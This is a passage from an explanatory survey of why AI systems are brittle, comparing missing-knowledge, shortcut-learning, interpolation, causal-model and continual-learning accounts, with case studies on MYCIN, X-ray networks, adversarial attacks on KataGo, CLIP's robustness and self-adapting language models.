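| Watson | The type of question | Scores weighted to suit old clues | Often, as low confidence | Engineers, within weeks |
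| SQuAD programs | One added sentence | Words that resembled the question | None in the original format | Researchers, but only for the kind of sentence used in retraining |
| Language models | Irrelevant clauses, typing errors, impossible premises | Probably habits from similar problems | Sometimes, mainly when information was missing | Developers, in later models |
| Models on ARC-AGI-3 | The whole game | Reasoning practised on other puzzles, plus notes | Not measured | The best model, during the game |
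| People reading | A wrong name, a contradiction | A close match in meaning | Often none | Often nobody |
| People with games and puzzles | The look of the game, the method needed | Knowledge of objects, a practised method | Obvious in the game, easy to miss in the puzzles | Players themselves; puzzle solvers often needed a hint |

MYCIN could check whether a word was on its list, but not whether the word raised a problem that its rules didn't cover, so it accepted "cholera". An ordinary trained classifier doesn't even check whether an input is like the data it was trained on.

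A system seems to signal trouble mainly when its builders designed it to, and mainly for the kinds of trouble they had in mind. The difference between rules and training doesn't fully explain which systems signal trouble, because some trained systems do. IBM trained Watson, and its engineers had worked hard on the confidence estimates that marked "Toronto" as doubtful. Programs trained on the later version of SQuAD could leave a question unanswered, because many of their training questions had no answer.

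People appear to adapt well in the last column, partly because the task gave them feedback. In the disguised game, a player who touched the wrong thing died at once and could try something else. An X-ray network gets no such feedback when it labels a healthy patient as sick. Without that kind of feedback, many of the students in the water jar experiment kept using a method that gave the wrong amount.

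Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for brittleness. More than one can be true, even of the same system.

### Missing knowledge

McCarthy and Lenat blamed the failures on a lack of everyday facts that specialists never think to mention. This explanation fits very well with MYCIN's advice on cholera and its inability to accept a patient's death as input.

A lack of knowledge does not explain language models' failures well. Their training text must have contained plenty of evidence that a small kiwi is still a kiwi, but o1-mini subtracted the small ones anyway. Similarly, the students who failed the tumour puzzle could recall most of the fortress story. In both cases, the solver probably had the knowledge it needed but did not use it.

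Brachman and Levesque make this objection to logic-based systems in general, which they compare to calculators for facts. They are slightly less critical of a rival tradition, started by Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, whose programs stored typical experiences and matched the present situation to them. A stored experience can at least suggest what to look at next, but these programs also had no overall design for deciding which memory to consult, or when to give up and try something else.

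### Any clue that predicts the answer

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the failures to what training rewards. A network learning to distinguish categories can use any feature that separates them in its data, and training gives it no information about how that feature relates to the rest of the object. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. The usual measure of error makes the problem worse because it tends to stop a network from learning more once it has found a simple predictor.

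A network's design, as well as its training data, affects which shortcuts it can learn. The network that separated stars from moons by their position had a separate connection for every part of the image. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere, could not have learned that shortcut.

Among the eight cases, the pneumonia experiment is the best evidence for this explanation, because the researchers varied only how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia.

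Some failures of X-ray networks have causes other than shortcuts. The network that missed nearly all the edema at Stanford had its threshold in the wrong place. MYCIN did not learn from examples, so it could not have learned a shortcut. The kiwi mistake looks like a shortcut, but nobody outside the companies can check whether the training problems rewarded using every number.

Geirhos and colleagues see a similar pattern in schools. A student who memorises a chapter can beat one who understands it if the exam question is how many elephants Hannibal had. They also adapt a rule the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals, and advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. Their advice is sensible, but it's also easy to blame any failure on an unnamed shortcut afterwards.

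### Too narrow a range of examples

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) argues that networks succeed by interpolation, estimating a new case from the known cases around it. This works where the examples are dense enough and fails beyond them.

They show this with a small network that learns a wavy curve, $y = \sin x$. It has one input, three layers of 300 units and one output, so the number of connections to adjust is

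$$300 + 300^2 + 300^2 + 300 = 180{,}600.$$

A model was trained on 10,000 points from a curve, with $x$ between −5 and 5, then tested on new points with $x$ between −15 and 15. Its predictions lay almost exactly on the curve inside the training range but were poor outside it, although anyone who knew the formula could have continued the curve indefinitely.

Hasson and colleagues then replaced the wave with an irregular curve that no simple formula describes, and gave the network 30,000 points spread over the whole range from −15 to 15. The network predicted new points on this curve well too. Someone who had learned the sine formula would have been wrong about most of it. Hasson and colleagues think the real world is more like the irregular curve, so wide experience is often more useful than a rule.

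Some researchers believe that brains, like trained networks, learn by fitting themselves to the examples they meet. A face-recognition network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people can recognise strangers, but it would do worse on East Asian faces if its pictures showed only Western ones. Psychologists find the same effect in people, who know roughly 5,000 faces and, on this account, are experts only in the kinds of face they usually meet. The simulations in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* give the idea some support because they suggest that this sort of fitting is a workable way to learn to see, but they are far from showing that brains do all their learning this way.

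A narrow range of training examples and a misleading clue can each cause failure without the other. The sine network had only one input, so it had no misleading clue to rely on, but it still failed outside its range. In the pneumonia experiment, the range of hospitals stayed the same while the usefulness of the clue changed. The two causes are easy to confuse because the same change can address both, as when adding pictures of cows on beaches widens the range and also breaks the link between cows and grass.

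A narrow range of experience could also explain why the chess master remembered real positions well but lost his advantage on random ones. In many other cases, this explanation is hard to test. The limits of the range are easy to see when a system has only one input, but nobody can define them for photographs or word problems. If the only evidence that a case lies outside the range is that the system got it wrong, the explanation can't be disproved. Hasson and colleagues also accept that current models of this type fall short on some high-level tasks.

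### No reusable parts or causal model

Gary Marcus thinks wider experience will never be enough. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argues that neural networks are bad at outliers because they have no good way to learn sufficiently abstract rules. He discusses a car with driver-assistance software that crashed into an overturned double trailer. According to the engineer Phil Koopman, the software had no training pictures of a trailer in that position. A person who had never seen an overturned trailer would still know not to drive into something big.

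Marcus and Steven Pinker made the same argument in the 1990s about the English past tense. People may learn "sang" and "thought" by their similarity to other verbs, but they can add "-ed" to a verb they have never heard. When Pinker wrote that Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev, readers understood him at once.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) adds that people build models of cause and effect and reuse the parts. Someone who has learned a video game can immediately try a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, whereas a network trained only to score points would need retraining.

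This account fits the cholera case even better than the missing-knowledge explanation does, because MYCIN connected diseases to drugs but had no model of how a disease kills. It also fits the program that answered "Jeff Dean", which matched the added sentence without checking who did what in which game.

However, Marcus also writes that "symbolic systems have always been good for outliers", and MYCIN was a symbolic system. The past-tense rule works on new verbs because any verb can go into it. MYCIN's rules also had blanks, but only things on its lists could fill them. A rule helps with an unfamiliar case only if somebody has stated it generally enough, and specialists often don't state their rules that way. Causal knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will find a solution either. Students who understood how to pour water between jars still missed a solution that took one subtraction.

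### No learning after deployment

In Deep Learning with Python, François Chollet explains such failures by noting that developers freeze a model's parameters after training. From then on, the model resembles a database that can only retrieve what it has stored. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because a trick question in which the weights are equal is common online. Developers patched that question, but small changes to it could still bring the mistake back.

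Chollet thinks intelligence requires the ability to extract reusable ideas from experience and to combine them in new ways on the spot. He compares the world to a kaleidoscope, where a few glass beads produce endless patterns. In his view, ordinary deep learning can extract these ideas, though it needs enormous amounts of data to do so, but it can't combine them in new ways on the spot.

The lack of learning partly fits most of the machine cases, since neither MYCIN nor an X-ray network changed in response to its mistakes. But it explains repeated failures better than first ones. Players of the disguised game also failed at first, and the students with the water jars did worse because they had kept learning.

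Some of the textbook's claims about current models are also out of date. It calls these models helpless when a task has no direct equivalent in their training data, with a partial exception for OpenAI's o3. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out dozens of new games by keeping notes on what it discovered, and no report of those tests mentions any change to its parameters. A model can evidently adapt within a task without changing its parameters, though it may have to start again in the next session.

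### A weak player that beats KataGo

The game of Go is a harder test for these explanations. Players take turns placing stones and can capture a group by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker had access to the KataGo network's output for any position but not to its parameters, and it practised against a frozen copy. The first version tricked KataGo into passing too early. The researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

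The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. More search helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million steps of search per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker is weak enough that human amateurs beat it.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost unbeatable.

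KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning also gave no useful warning. It typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network might use nearby stones to judge whether a group is safe, a method resembling a shortcut that works for ordinary groups but not for big rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by building a Go program around a transformer. It won two of three games against professionals, but a newly trained attacker beat it 78% of the time, so the weakness can occur without a convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never have its misjudgment of rings exposed. Its experience would then be narrow despite a huge number of games.

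If so, training on ring positions should help, and it did, up to a point. In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker almost stopped winning. But after more training, it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo by using a slightly different ring. By May 2024, KataGo had trained much more on rings, yet another attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

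Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and the attacker against each other in turn for nine rounds, which made attacks harder but did not stop them. KataGo learned to beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one won 42% of games at the same amount of search. A different attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing used for KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096.

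To a human player, the rings look much alike and are equally hard to defend against. KataGo had trained on many of them and still did not generalize to new ones. This supports Marcus's view that such networks lack a sufficiently general concept, in this case of a ring. But the rings made up only a few tenths of a percent of its training, and Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence.

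The comparison with people is also not quite fair, because nobody can play thousands of games against a professional who doesn't learn from them. A human who lost a ring this way would presumably be careful next time, which supports Chollet's view. Tseng and colleagues suggest but did not test a defence that updates the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

### Training a network to recombine words

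Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the claim about reusable parts more directly in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Nature, 2023). They taught people and a network a tiny invented language whose phrases stand for rows of coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, "fep" seems to mean "three times". Someone who then learns that "zup" means a yellow circle should be able to work out "zup fep" without having seen it.

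The 25 people who tried these puzzles got about 81% right. The network was a standard transformer with no built-in rules for combining words. Lake and Baroni trained it on a long series of such languages and changed the word meanings each time, so memorising what "dax" meant in one language didn't help in the next. Given a few examples of a new language, the network then did about as well as the people, without any change to its parameters.

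The network's close match to people is less surprising given that the researchers also trained it to make the kinds of mistake people make. More importantly, it could recombine new words at all. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need something like symbols to do this, but practice was enough for this network.

But the practice had to cover the right kind of combination. On two standard tests, the network did very well when a familiar sentence pattern contained a new word, but it got everything wrong when the answers had to be longer than in training or the sentences had new and more complex structures. This looks a lot like the failure on the sine curve beyond 5, except that the training examples lacked kinds of combination rather than values of $x$.

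### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to avoid the usual drop in accuracy under distribution shift. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, one version of CLIP scored 76.2%, the same as a conventional network trained on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the conventional network scored 25.2%.

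Unlike the conventional network, CLIP learned from captions instead of fixed labels, used a different training objective, and trained on far more pictures, of far more kinds. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. In one experiment, they recovered the original captions for part of ImageNet and trained a model like CLIP on the captioned pictures. It was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. They concluded that the diversity of the pictures explained most of CLIP's advantage, and that the captions and the training objective contributed little.

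This is good evidence for Hasson and colleagues, but diverse training data could have helped CLIP in two ways. CLIP might have learned from varied pictures what a dog looks like in any style, or it might simply have seen many sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures and retraining CLIP. The retrained model lost some accuracy on certain tests but stayed much more robust than a network trained on ImageNet, so near-copies of the test pictures were not the main reason for CLIP's robustness.

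But they had removed only the closest matches, and plenty of other sketches and paintings remained. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered out whole styles. When CLIP was trained only on natural photographs, its accuracy on drawings and other artwork fell sharply. Much of its apparent ability to handle new styles had come from training on those styles. Broad data makes a model more robust largely because fewer inputs fall outside what it was trained on.

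### Models that keep learning in use

No dataset will cover every situation, so an alternative is to let a model keep learning from what it encounters. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a passage from SQuAD, write notes on what the passage implied, and then train on those notes. It then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. The model could therefore store new information in its parameters, and restating the information first helped a lot.

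However, as the model learned from more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. This is an old problem with neural networks that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) found that after ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. They then gave the model a large store of separate memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to the new facts. It learned about as much, and its score on the older questions fell by only 11%.

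In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use a model as its own teacher. One copy is given a worked example, and the other learns to respond as the first does, but without the example. The researchers report that a single model trained this way could learn several skills in turn with little loss of the earlier ones.

These methods might make it unnecessary to freeze a model to prevent forgetting, but a model that keeps learning also needs reliable material to learn from, which the researchers supplied in all three studies. An X-ray network at a new hospital receives a stream of images, most of them without confirmed diagnoses. If it trained on its own answers, it could become more confident in the same shortcut. The water-jar students had a milder version of this problem, because every practice puzzle confirmed a method that would soon fail.
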